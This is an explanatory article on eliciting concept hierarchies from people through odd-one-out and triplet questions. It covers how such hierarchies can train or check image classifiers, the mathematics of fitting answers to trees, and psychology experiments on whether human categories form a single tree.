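# Eliciting concept hierarchies from people to align image classifiers with human categories

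## Labels, categories and questions about similarity

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "beagle" or "school bus". Engineers usually train it on a large collection of pictures, each labeled with one category name. These labels don't record that a beagle is a dog, that dogs and owls are both animals, or that a school bus is neither. People know these relationships, and a researcher can learn them by showing people three pictures at a time and asking which is least like the other two. With enough answers, the researcher can build a tree in which narrow groups sit inside broader ones. This tree is called a concept hierarchy, and getting it from people through questions designed for the purpose is called elicitation. Researchers have used such hierarchies both to train vision models and to check them.

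### How a classifier learns from labels

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. For each picture the network produces a probability for every class on its list. Training compares those probabilities with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The measure of mismatch is the loss, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. For a picture whose label is the class *c*, it comes to

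loss = −log p(*c*),

where p(*c*) is the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. The label enters the calculation as a row of zeros with a single one in the right place (a "one-hot" vector), so every other class drops out.

Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a husky. Both give "husky" a probability of 0.6, but one puts the remaining 0.4 on "beagle" and the other puts it on "motorcycle". Both have a cross-entropy loss of about 0.51, because the loss does not depend on which wrong label gets the remaining probability. The labels in this example come from *When Labels Have Structure* (2026), which describes cross-entropy as still the default almost everywhere in image classification. In a higher-stakes example from *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019), a self-driving car makes a small error if it mistakes a lamppost for a tree, but a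 terrible one if it mistakes a person for a tree.

### Where the ready-made hierarchies come from

To tell a classifier's near misses from its absurd errors, someone has to specify how the classes are related. The most common source for these relations is WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms, each for one concept, and links the sets by relations of meaning (Miller, 1995). The main relation between nouns is "is a kind of". For example, a sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. A noun concept usually has only one immediate parent, so the noun hierarchy is close to a tree structure.

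ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, is organised using WordNet's hierarchy of concepts. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 of WordNet's synonym sets. Most classifiers learn from only the 1,000 classes used in an annual competition. The organisers chose these so that no class is an ancestor of another, and gave each image in the classification task one label, so the training data doesn't include the hierarchy. It can easily be restored from WordNet. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) takes 55 broad concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, looks up which of them are above each class in WordNet, and adds those labels to the images without asking people to provide them.

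The 1,000 classes also cover the world unevenly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds of dog among them and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures (32 by 32 pixels), has a hierarchy that its makers chose themselves. It has 100 classes of 600 images, grouped into 20 superclasses of five classes each, so every image has a "fine" and a "coarse" label. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the full list, which mixes several principles. "Insects" is a biological group, "food containers" is based on use, and "large carnivores" is based on size and diet, so it includes the wolf but not the fox (a "medium-sized mammal"). Bicycles and pickup trucks are in "vehicles 1", while lawn-mowers and rockets are in "vehicles 2". Mushrooms are in "fruit and vegetables", though Krizhevsky admits under the list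 that they are not really either. Mixing principles matters mainly if the superclasses stand in for how people sort things, rather than serving as a convenience.

A category tree can be used to grade how severe a classifier's mistakes are. Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of an error by the height in WordNet of the lowest category that contains both the correct class and the predicted one. Across well-known networks up to 2019, the number of errors fell steeply, but the proportions of mild and severe errors hardly changed. The competition's organisers also once scored entries using the hierarchy, but they stopped because the hierarchical score ranked entries in the same order as the flat scores.

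A network trained on flat labels still learns some of the class hierarchy. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) examined which classes networks confuse and found that the confusions fall into blocks that match WordNet's groups, although training had not used the hierarchy. Huskies look like other dogs, so a network that learns from appearance will pick up that similarity, but it is likely to miss relations that appearance does not reveal.

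### Three levels of category

The vocabulary for broad and narrow categories comes from psychology. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a category as a number of objects that people treat as equivalent, and a taxonomy as a system in which each category except the top one lies entirely inside one wider category. For example, a pet spaniel is also a dog and an animal. "Dog" is the basic level here, the widest category whose members still have a great deal in common, including their general shape. "Animal" is superordinate, and its members share only a few attributes. "Spaniel" is subordinate, and it adds little information because spaniels share most of their common attributes with other dogs. Rosch and colleagues argued from a series of experiments that people first and most readily divide up the world at the basic level.

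A flat list of labels can mix these levels without anyone noticing. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, notes that the 1,000 ImageNet classes include over a hundred kinds of dog and about as many kinds of bird, but neither "dog" nor "bird". The food classes, such as pizza and bagel, are basic ones. A network trained on this list has to label an unfamiliar dog with a breed, perhaps "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and a user may well assume from the specific name that the network has detailed knowledge.

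### Two ways to ask

Writing out a taxonomy is slow, and few people could do it well. Researchers can instead ask many small questions, each about a triplet (three images shown together), and infer the taxonomy from the answers. Two forms of question are the most common.

*Hierarchical Annotation of Images with Two-Alternative-Forced-Choice Metric Learning* (Hellinga and Menkovski, 2019) used anchored questions, in which the respondent chooses which of two images is more like a third, the reference image. *Knowledge Elicitation using Deep Metric Learning and Psychometric Testing* (Yin, Menkovski and Pechenizkiy, 2020) used odd-one-out questions, in which the respondent sees three images and picks the one least like the other two.

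The information an answer gives depends on the form of the question. Let d(A, B) be how dissimilar images A and B seem to a person. If A is the anchor and the person chooses B over C, the answer means that d(A, B) < d(A, C), but it doesn't show how similar B and C are to each other. If the person instead names C as the odd one out, the natural reading is that A and B are the closest pair, which gives two comparisons, d(A, B) < d(A, C) and d(A, B) < d(B, C).

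Either way, the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of images. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025) asked 5,038 online workers anchored questions about 600 photographs of materials such as wool, brass and oil. Six hundred images form about 36 million triplets, each with three possible anchors. That makes about 107 million possible questions, and the workers answered 1.87 million.

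The third image also affects the judgement. In the same study, people judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, and dissimilar when the alternative was tin. Because each answer depends on the third image, a researcher who wants a general measure of how similar two images are has to average over many third images. The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used separate instructions for its odd-one-out task, one asking about appearance and another about what the things are for. When people are asked only "Which is the odd one out?", they decide for themselves which of these to compare.

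### From answers to points, and from points to a tree

Four images, of a spaniel, a beagle, an owl and a truck, are enough to show how odd-one-out answers can produce a tree. They form four triplets. Suppose a person picks the owl as the odd one out in the triplet with both dogs, and the truck in the other three.

An embedding uses these answers to give each image a position, with images that seem alike close together. A single line is enough for this person's answers, with the spaniel at 0, the beagle at 1, the owl at 5 and the truck at 14. These positions match every answer. Among spaniel, owl and truck, for example, the spaniel and owl are the closest pair, 5 apart, so the truck is the odd one out. The exact numbers are arbitrary, since all four answers would still hold with the truck at 40. Real collections need more dimensions, and Hellinga and Menkovski used eight. They also trained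 a neural network to compute the positions from the pictures, so it can place pictures nobody was asked about.

Hierarchical clustering then turns positions into a tree. One common version joins the two nearest images into a group, then keeps joining the nearest pair of images or groups until everything is in one group. It measures the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members. Here the two dogs join at distance 1, the owl joins them at 5, and the truck at 14. A dendrogram is a diagram of these joins, with each fork drawn at a height equal to the distance of the join. This one contains a group of dogs inside a group of animals inside a group of everything. The reader supplies these names, because the person only picked out pictures.

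A trained classifier also treats some images as more similar than others. It computes a long list of numbers for each image, called the representation, before producing an answer, and its later calculations treat images with similar lists as similar. Researchers can therefore work out a network's answer to an odd-one-out question. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* takes the lists from the layer just before the output, multiplies them entry by entry for each pair of images, and adds up the products. The pair with the largest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. If the lists were (3, 1) for the spaniel, (2, 2) for the owl and (0, 3) for the truck, the totals would be 8 for spaniel and owl, 6 for owl and truck, and 3 for spaniel and truck. The truck would be the odd one out for this imaginary network,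 as it was for the imaginary person.

Vision models often do not judge similarity as people do. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of surface features such as texture and background colour.

### Why not simply use WordNet?

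If a tree of concepts already exists, and costs nothing, the case for questioning people has to rest on its being the wrong tree. Hellinga and Menkovski offer snowy mountains and skiing. The two are far apart in WordNet, where a mountain belongs with land formations and skiing with sports, but photographs of them are full of the same snow and slopes. The example goes back to Li, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Building and Using a Semantivisual Image Hierarchy*, who add that "tower" and "business district" are 15 parent nodes apart in WordNet. They also say that sharks and whales ought to be neighbours in a tree of images. (CIFAR-100 files the shark under fish and the whale under aquatic mammals.)

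These examples are illustrations, not measurements of how people group the pictures. Schmidt and colleagues did measure something close. They used a standard numerical model of word senses to compute how similar their materials were in meaning, and compared the result with people's answers about the photographs. Similarity of meaning accounted for 11% of the variation in those answers, whereas models of this general type have accounted for up to half when people judge the similarity of words. The 11% figure probably overstates the gap between words and pictures for ordinary objects, because close-up photographs of materials encourage people to judge by colour and texture. It also comes from word vectors, not the WordNet tree. Still, such a low figure makes it hard to assume that a hierarchy of word meanings can serve as a hierarchy of pictures.

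People do not sort pictures by looks alone, as the example of the fox, the starfish and the cat shows, and Li and colleagues found trees built purely from visual features hard to interpret. The purpose of the sorting also matters. Yin and colleagues imagine a collection of pets arranged by cuteness, where knowing that whitefish and goldfish are both fish does not help in placing them beside a cat. In *Building Hierarchies of Concepts via Crowdsourcing*, Sun, Fox and colleagues (2015) object more generally that a ready-made tree may be too abstract for the task or unsuited to it.

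### Shaping a model and checking one

A hierarchy elicited from people can be used to train a vision model or to check a finished one. It can shape training, for instance, through a loss that penalises confusing distant categories more than confusing close ones, or through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. To check a finished model, researchers can compare its groupings with people's and see where they differ. This doesn't change the model, but it can be useful even if no one knows how to fix the problems it reveals.

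Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared models with human odd-one-out answers, then fine-tuned the models to match human judgements more closely. Before fine-tuning, the models captured fine relations, such as those among dog breeds, much better than broad ones, such as the fact that dogs and fish are both alive. Fine-tuning needed far more data than the comparison. There were millions of human answers, but they covered only a few thousand images, too few to fine-tune a large model on directly, so the researchers first trained a model to imitate the human respondents and used it to generate answers about many more images.

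Both uses require a human concept hierarchy as a target, but Sun and colleagues warn that one may not exist. Even if every respondent answers as well as possible, the relations between concepts can be ambiguous, and there may be no single hierarchy that fits all the answers.

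## What comparison questions can reveal that labels cannot

A collection of 1,000 images, with 100 in each of ten classes, contains 166,167,000 different triplets. A researcher could ask people which image is the odd one out in any of these triplets, but the labels imply an answer only when exactly two of the images share a class, which is true of 44,550,000 triplets (27%). In another 120,000,000 (72%), the images come from three different classes, such as a dog, an owl and a truck, and a flat list of labels gives no reason to pick one over the others. In the remaining 1,617,000 (1%), all three images have the same label, so the labels again give no reason to pick one.

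Even when two of three images share a label, it is an assumption that a respondent would pick the third as the odd one out. Someone who sees a husky in snow, a dachshund on a sofa and a wolf in snow may well pick the dachshund, although the husky and the dachshund are both labelled "dog". Using more labels doesn't help either. If the same 1,000 images are divided into 100 classes of ten, the share of triplets that span three classes, for which the labels imply no answer, rises to 97%.

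These counts exaggerate how much a respondent has to supply. If people judge purely by class, every triplet of a dog, an owl and a truck gets the same answer, and ten classes form only 120 combinations of three. The labels then leave out only a single tree over the ten classes, but a flat list of ten labels is compatible with 34,459,425 trees, even counting only rooted binary ones. These start from one group holding everything and split each group in two until single items remain. The count comes from building a tree one class at a time. A tree with k classes has 2k − 1 places where the next class could attach, so the total for ten classes is 3 × 5 × 7 × … × 17. *Adaptive Hierarchical Clustering Using Ordinal Queries* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) uses the general formula for n items, (2n − 3)! / ((n − 2)! 2ⁿ⁻²), in its proofs.

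### When answers fit a tree

A respondent who follows a tree picks the item that branches off first as the odd one out. Given a spaniel, a beagle and a truck, they pick the truck, because the tree separates it from the dogs before it separates the dogs from each other. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe note that two different binary trees always disagree about at least one triplet, so a complete set of answers fits at most one tree. For ten items, 120 answers are enough to single out one of the 34 million possible trees.

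Asking which of three items is the odd one out assumes that every fork in the hierarchy has two branches. Someone who thinks of dogs, birds and fish as three equal branches of "animal" has no odd one out to name, and a form that forces a choice will record a split they never had in mind. *Building Taxonomies with Triplet Queries* (Firmani, Galhotra and colleagues) allows for this by letting respondents answer that none of the three stands apart.

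Most of the theory here comes from evolutionary biology, where biologists use the same mathematics to reconstruct the family tree of species. They write ab|c for "a and b go together against c". The most useful rule combines two overlapping answers. If ab|c and bc|d, then ab|d must also hold. Suppose a person puts the spaniel and the beagle together against an owl, and the beagle and the owl together against a truck. In a tree, the first answer requires a group that contains both dogs but not the owl, and the second requires a group that contains the beagle and the owl but not the truck. Both groups contain the beagle, and groups that share a member are always nested. Only the second group contains the owl, so the first must be inside it. The truck is outside the second group and therefore outside the first, so the dogs go together against the truck.

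If the same person is then shown the spaniel, the beagle and the truck and picks the beagle as the odd one out, perhaps because the spaniel is sitting in a truck, no tree fits all three answers. No clustering method can fix this, because the answers contradict each other.

Hellmuth, Wieseke and colleagues (2017), in *Phylogenomics with Paralogs*, list this rule and two similar ones, one of which is that ab|c and ad|c together imply bd|c. They also state a theorem that makes the rules a complete test when every triplet has exactly one answer. In that case, the answers fit a tree if and only if they include everything that any two of them together imply. Two answers together imply something new only when they share two items, so a researcher can check a full set by looking at four images at a time. Four images form four triplets, which allow 81 patterns of answers, and only 15 of those patterns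 fit a tree. A respondent who answered at random would pass on about 19% of sets of four, so pass rates should be judged against that figure.

Researchers rarely have an answer for every triplet, but they can check whether any tree fits a partial set with BUILD, a top-down algorithm from 1981. For each answer, BUILD links the two items that go together. If the links leave the items in separate pieces, those pieces become the top branches, and the algorithm repeats the step inside each piece, using only the answers that lie wholly within it. If the links join all the items into one piece, no first split is possible and no tree fits. *Tree Learning* (Avdiukhin, Yaroslavtsev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ab|c, ac|d and ad|b. These answers link a to b, c and d, so any first split would cut a link and violate the answer behind it. The paper also proves that any n − 1 different triplets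 on n items can receive contradictory answers, so with ten classes, nine questions can be enough to produce answers that no tree fits.

### How many questions it takes

Asking about every triplet is wasteful because earlier answers determine many later ones. If only one of a triplet's three possible answers is consistent with what the respondent has already said, there is no need to ask about that triplet. *The Matroid Structure of Representative Triple Sets and Triple-Closure Computation* (2017) uses this criterion to compute everything that a set of answers implies.

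Researchers need far fewer questions if they can choose each one after seeing the previous answers. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe analyse a method that they trace to Pearl and Tarsi, who devised it in 1986 for trees of causes. The method adds items to a tree one by one. To place a wolf, the researcher picks a fork in the tree, takes one item from each of its two branches, and asks which two of the three, including the wolf, belong together. If the person pairs the wolf with one of the other items, the wolf belongs somewhere in that item's branch. If the person pairs the other two, the wolf belongs outside that fork. If the researcher chooses the fork well, each answer rules out about half of the remaining places.

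With error-free answers this takes at most n log₂ n questions. For 1,000 images that is fewer than 10,000, out of 166 million possible ones. No method could do much better in the worst case. Each answer has only three possible values, so it takes about 6,000 of them just to tell all the possible trees apart. For ten classes the same reasoning gives a minimum of 16, and the insertion method never needs more than 21. (These figures are for binary trees. In the worst case, a tree with very wide forks takes on the order of n² questions, however cleverly anyone chooses them.)

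If the researcher instead has to write all the questions in advance, the number of questions must grow as n³, in proportion to the number of triplets, even if every answer is correct. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove this with a balanced tree whose lowest groups hold four items each, split into two pairs. Only questions about three items from the same group reveal its pairs, and someone who doesn't yet know the groups will almost never write one. For 1,024 images, a fixed questionnaire needs about 22 million questions to find the tree even half the time.

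That bound is for recovering the tree exactly, and nearly all of the questions are needed to settle its lowest branches. If a researcher scrambled the pairing inside every group of four in the same tree of 1,024 images, the tree would still predict all but about six in a million of the answers. Random questions work well if the aim is only to predict most further answers. Avdiukhin and colleagues show that, leaving aside logarithmic factors, on the order of n/ε questions are enough for an error rate of ε. If no tree fits the answers perfectly, it takes on the order of n/ε² to come within ε of the best tree. A modest number of random questions can therefore recover broad groups, but a good score on random triplets is almost no evidence that the finest distinctions are right. Finding out how a respondent subdivides terriers, for example, requires questions that compare terriers with each other.

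Recovering flat groups also takes few comparisons, but labels already provide such groups. *Near-Optimal Comparison Based Clustering* (2020) proves that on the order of n(ln n)² comparisons, collected without choosing which questions to ask, are enough to exactly recover a fixed number of groups among n items.

### What errors do

People sometimes give wrong answers because they misclick or get tired. If each answer is right with some fixed probability above one half, and repeating a question gives an independent answer, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's error-tolerant search still needs a number of questions that grows only as n log n for n items. Repeating every question and taking the majority answer would multiply the number of questions by a factor that grows with log n.

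Repeating a question does not correct an error if the respondent gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose items a and b are paired at the bottom of a tree, with c next to them. Only a question about all three can reveal this arrangement, because any question that combines two of them with an outside item has the outside item as its answer, however the three are arranged. A permanent error on that one question is therefore undetectable and makes exact recovery of the tree impossible. Braverman, Ergun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Hierarchical Clustering*, prove that the upper part of the tree is still recoverable, using on the order of n² to n³ questions for n items, depending on how faithful the result has to be. Their method leaves groups of up to 50,000 log n items unresolved, a limit far larger than an entire collection of 1,000 images. The theorem therefore shows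 that large-scale structure can in principle be recovered despite permanent errors, but it offers no guarantee for an experiment of ordinary size.

Questions about four items work better. They ask how the items divide into two pairs, so any outside item d can provide evidence that a and b belong together, separate from c and d. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Phylogenetic Reconstruction from Sampled Quartets*, prove that a random sample of these questions is enough to find a tree close to the true one, and that the sample only has to grow in proportion to the number of items, n. This works at any error rate below two thirds, the rate of pure guessing, although the number of questions needed per item rises steeply as the error rate approaches that level. The resulting tree has no root, so it doesn't show which split comes first.

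Chatziafratis and Makarychev (2022), in *Triplet Reconstruction and all other Phylogenetic CSPs are Approximation Resistant*, prove a discouraging result about triplet answers that conflict in arbitrary ways. A tree drawn at random agrees with a third of the answers on average. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption common in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when some tree agrees with almost all of the answers. This is a worst case, in which an adversary picks both the questions and the mistakes. The theorem of Arvanitakis and colleagues covers random questions and random mistakes, and a bored respondent's mistakes are closer to random than to adversarial.

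The positive results on noise assume that mistakes on different questions are independent, but human mistakes often aren't. A person who believes that whales are fish will contradict the zoologist's tree on every triplet where that belief affects the answer. This is less of a problem for elicitation, because the researcher wants the respondent's own tree, in which whales are fish. An answer is an error only if it departs from what the respondent thinks.

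### Why answers can trouble bottom-up clustering

If a researcher requires the tree to respect particular answers, a procedure that keeps joining the nearest groups can reach a point where every remaining merge would violate one of those answers. Chatziafratis, Niazadeh and Charikar (2018) point out in *Hierarchical Clustering with Structural Constraints* that two answers are enough to cause this.

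Suppose a person groups a spaniel and a beagle apart from a sofa, and an owl and a robin apart from a lawn. Many trees satisfy both answers. But suppose the distances are based on colour, and the spaniel is standing on grass, the owl is as brown as the sofa, and the beagle and the robin are both in snow. The algorithm joins spaniel with lawn, owl with sofa, and beagle with robin. None of these joins violates either answer, but joining any two of the three resulting groups would. Joining spaniel and lawn with owl and sofa would group the spaniel with the sofa without the beagle. Joining spaniel and lawn with beagle and robin would group the robin with the lawn without the owl. Joining owl and sofa with beagle and robin would group the beagle with the sofa without the spaniel.

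Each answer constrains the order of joins, and a method that looks only at the nearest pair can't detect when a join that seems harmless will block a necessary one later. Top-down methods avoid this problem because they can treat the spaniel and the beagle as a single item until a split separates them from the sofa. When answers conflict, Chatziafratis and colleagues let the algorithm break some of them, with a larger penalty for breaking one near the top of the tree.

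A researcher who first turns the answers into an embedding and then clusters the points can always finish the tree, because the clustering step uses only the points. The finished tree may therefore contradict some of the answers. The choice of rule for joining groups also matters. *Foundations of Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2018) tests joining rules that work directly from comparisons. Rules that measure groups by their nearest or farthest members have weak guarantees of recovering a known hierarchy exactly, even when the algorithm can choose its comparisons. Rules that average over members have good guarantees with comparisons the algorithm did not choose.

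### Clustering always returns a tree

The most serious objection to all of this is that a dendrogram is not evidence of a hierarchy. Hierarchical clustering outputs a tree for any table of distances, and *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) points out that obtaining a dendrogram doesn't mean that the data contain nested groups.

An example with four grey patches shows how this can mislead. Patches A, B, C and D have brightness 0, 10, 21 and 33, and a person judges them by brightness alone. The patches lie along a scale and don't form groups. Clustering by farthest members still joins A with B at distance 10, C with D at 12, and the two pairs at 33, which gives a tree with a dark pair and a light pair. When the person sees B, C and D, the closest two are B and C, so D is the odd one out, but in the tree it is B. The person's four answers are AB|C,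 AB|D, CD|A and BC|D. In a tree, AB|C and BC|D together imply AC|D, which contradicts CD|A. No tree can therefore fit all four answers, and the dendrogram doesn't show this.

The most direct check is therefore to test the answers before any clustering. A researcher can draw foursomes at random, ask all four triplets in each, and count how many foursomes fit a tree. Random answers would fit about 19% of the time. For questions about four items, *Strong Testability of Full Quartet Consistency with Polynomial Query Bounds* (Lin, 2026) proves that the number of questions needed to tell answers that fit a tree from answers that are far from every tree depends only on what counts as far, not on the size of the collection. If "far" means that at least 10% of the answers would have to change to fit a tree, the proven bound is about 69,000 questions, which is small beside the 41 billion foursomes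 in 1,000 images but a lot to ask of a person. The test may also reject a respondent over a single slip, since acceptance is guaranteed only for answers that fit a tree perfectly.

Asking the same question repeatedly makes it possible to distinguish a person's slips from the structure of their judgments. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, use how often a person gives each answer to an anchored question to compute an index of how well the answers fit a strict hierarchy, in which the dissimilarity of two items depends only on the height of the fork where they separate. In such a hierarchy, the truck separates from the spaniel and the beagle at the same fork, so a person asked which dog is more like the truck should choose each half of the time. A steady preference for one dog counts against a strict hierarchy, even if the person always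 names the truck as the odd one out. A second index tests for an additive tree, a looser structure in which dissimilarity is the length of the path between two items and branches may have any length. The grey patches would pass this test because a line is a special case of an additive tree, so passing it is weaker evidence for nested categories than the word "tree" suggests.

Statisticians can also test whether the groups in a dendrogram reflect more than chance. In *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014) use simulation to test the splits in sequence and correct for the number of tests. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the joining steps, on the idea that real groups should reappear after small disturbances. These methods guard against groups that arise from a handful of odd measurements, but they help less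 when the items lie on a continuum. Small disturbances to the grey patches would leave the dark pair and the light pair intact, so the tree would still misrepresent how the respondent sees them.

A fairer test is to hold back some of the answers, build both an embedding and a tree from the rest, and see which predicts the held-back answers better. The tree should predict them as well as the embedding it came from, not merely better than a random tree, which would get a third right. No tree can match the embedding for the grey patches, because positions on a line reproduce all four answers and the best possible tree reproduces only three.

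## Experiments on whether people's categories form a single tree

The checks described so far apply to one set of answers at a time. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been running experiments on whether people in general have a single hierarchy. The results strongly support one layer of the tree, the one with categories like "dog" and "chair", but give much less support to the idea that the layers above it fit together in only one way.

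### The level people agree on

The best evidence for shared structure is still the twelve experiments by Rosch and colleagues. In the first, 200 students saw names such as "furniture", "chair" or "kitchen chair" and had a little over a minute per name to list attributes of the things named. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 students who saw the name listed it. "Furniture" had three attributes, and none after seven judges corrected the lists. Chair, table and lamp averaged nine before correction, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair and floor lamp averaged only 10.3, which suggests that almost everything people know about a kitchen chair is what they know about chairs in general.

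Rosch and colleagues found a similar result for shape by overlaying the outlines of two objects and drawing the average. Students could name the average of two objects of the same basic kind, such as two chairs, 78% of the time. Furniture has no common shape, so unless students could still make out the chair or the bed in an average of the two, they recognised it as furniture no better than chance. Students were also fastest to confirm that a name fitted a picture when the name was basic (535 milliseconds, against 591 for broader names and 659 for narrower ones). When they named pictures freely, they used the basic name about 99% of the time.

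One of the experiments with children closely resembled an odd-one-out question. A child saw three photographs and put together "the two that are alike". The matching pair belonged either to one basic category, as with two cats and a car, or only to a broader one, as with a cat, a fish and a car. Three-year-olds got 99% of the basic pairs right but only 55% of the broader pairs, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Four-year-olds got 96% of the broader pairs right.

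By the age of four, children reliably separate animals from vehicles. But these experiments could not have found a second tree, because the third photograph always came from the opposite superordinate category, so every triplet had one sensible answer. For the adult experiments, five judges had to agree unanimously on a single broader category for each item, and the researchers excluded "food" from the start because it cuts across other taxonomies. This selection was reasonable for a study of category levels, but it removed most of the cases that could show whether people's categories form a single tree.

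### Living things, experts and other cultures

Plants and animals are the most promising domain for a shared hierarchy. In *Objects, parts, and categories*, Tversky and Hemenway point to research that found regularities in classification across languages. Scholars had previously thought that category groupings were conventional and differed from culture to culture. The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that people everywhere recognise natural groups at about the level of the genus, such as oak and maple, and that the first plant names in a language refer to these groups.

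Rosch and colleagues expected their students to treat oak and maple as basic too, but the students didn't. "Tree" already had nine attributes, and oak, maple and birch averaged only 10.3. Berlin argued that people who live in one ecological zone meet only a few varieties of each genus, so the differences between oaks and maples are plain to them. Rosch and colleagues concluded that there are probably two possible basic levels in the natural world, and that their city-dwelling students did not know enough to use the lower one.

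Expertise has a similar effect. One of their participants, a former aircraft mechanic, listed far more attributes for airplanes than other people did, and pictured them from underneath, with the engines in view. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested the effect of expertise systematically and found that experts in their own field used narrow names as often as basic ones, and categorised just as fast at the narrow level as at the basic level. These findings are consistent with a tree, since the expert's tree has more developed lower branches but could still agree with the novice's above them.

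Other differences do change the branches. The Karam of the New Guinea Highlands do not count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer examined why in a 1967 paper that Rosch and colleagues cite. Rosch and colleagues claimed only that the principle by which categories form is universal, not the content of the categories. A language can also lack many names above and below the basic level. In taxonomies of clothing, tools, fruit and similar categories, American Sign Language had settled signs for 90% of the basic-level items but only 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates, although its users live among the same objects as English speakers.

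### A car seat is a chair but not furniture

In a tree, a member of a category also belongs to every category above it. If a car seat is a chair and a chair is furniture, then a car seat must be furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases in which people accept the first two statements and reject the third.

Twenty students rated 80 objects, first as members of a narrower category (bed, chair, lamp, shelf or case) and then as furniture. They also rated the narrower categories themselves as furniture. Ten of the 20 accepted that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. Thirteen answered the same way about a ski lift's chair. Overall, this pattern occurred in 22% of the cases where a student had accepted the narrower category as furniture. In a second experiment, with 22 students,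 eight broad categories and 121 objects, the rate was 21.2%.

Hampton chose the objects to break the chain and was aiming for a rate of 25%, so these percentages don't estimate how often it breaks in ordinary life. The rate ranged from 2% for saws as tools to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils (a flick-knife is a knife but not a kitchen utensil). The experiments establish that such cases exist and that people are untroubled by them. In the second experiment, students rated the narrower categories again after working through all the awkward objects, and were no less confident than before of statements such as "clocks are furniture".

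Ambiguity could explain this result, since "lamp" might have one sense that covers car headlights and another that covers things in living rooms. If so, students who used the living-room sense should have denied that a headlight is a lamp. Hampton tested this on the 44 objects for which between a quarter and three quarters of the answers put the object in the narrower category but not the broader one. In the other answers about these objects, students rejected the object from both categories 230 times, as the ambiguity theory predicts, but accepted it in both 232 times. Double meanings can therefore explain only about half of the objects.

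Hampton's explanation is that people judge category membership by resemblance. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it. A chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and is found in homes. These two sets of shared features hardly overlap, so people can judge a car seat to be a chair but not furniture. On this account, "chairs are furniture" means something like "chairs are typically furniture". Hampton also cites earlier fieldwork in which people judged a scrub oak to be an oak but not a tree.

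These questions were about words, and applying the result to triplets of pictures requires a further inference. Suppose someone pairs a car seat with an armchair, leaving out a wardrobe, and pairs the armchair with the wardrobe, leaving out a steering wheel. If their categories form a tree, they must also pair the car seat with the wardrobe, leaving out the steering wheel. The same person could plausibly pair the car seat with the steering wheel instead, though Hampton didn't test this.

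A person's category boundaries also shift over time. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They consistently judged chairs to be furniture and cucumbers not to be, but for in-between items such as bookends they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. Trees elicited from the same person on different days may therefore differ at the category boundaries, even if the person made no mistakes.

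### Foods by kind and by occasion

Hampton's cases are trouble for one branch at a time. A domain with two complete and competing ways of sorting is a larger problem, and food is the best-studied example. Ross and Murphy (1999), in *Food for thought*, ran seven studies on it. When people named the categories that foods such as a bagel belong to, about 50% of their answers were kinds of food, such as grain, and 42% were occasions, such as breakfast. (These figures come from the summary in Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization*.)

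People sorted foods into groups mainly by kind of food and less by occasion. In similarity ratings and a speeded priming test, occasions came to mind less readily than kinds, but more readily than categories invented for the experiment. People also used both kind and occasion to guess at unfamiliar properties of foods, though for different sorts of property. Shafto and colleagues give the example of steak, which is high in iron because it is a meat but often comes with wine because it is a dinner food.

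Asked to pick the odd one out of a bagel, an egg and a bowl of pasta, a person might choose the egg because the other two are the same kind of food, or the pasta because the other two are breakfast foods. If someone groups by kind in some triplets and by occasion in others, no single tree will fit all their answers, even though each answer makes sense. The same problem arises with animals. Shafto and colleagues point out that bats go with dolphins as mammals but with eagles as creatures that fly.

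When one system of categories dominates, as kind of food did in the sorting, the method may be part of the reason, which would weaken the result as support for a single tree. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) relay Murphy's later criticism that many free-sorting studies used a small number of items that fell easily into obvious taxonomic groups. *Naturalistic food categories are driven by subjective estimates* used an online triplet task with 36 foods. The strongest influence on similarity was most closely related to how processed people thought the foods were, rather than to kind or occasion, and the next strongest to their estimates of sugar and fat. A clustering step still produced the familiar sweets, fats, starches, fruits and vegetables, but degree of processing is a scale, like the brightness of the grey patches, and a tree can represent a scale only by dividing it into separate groups.

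### Similar in what respect?

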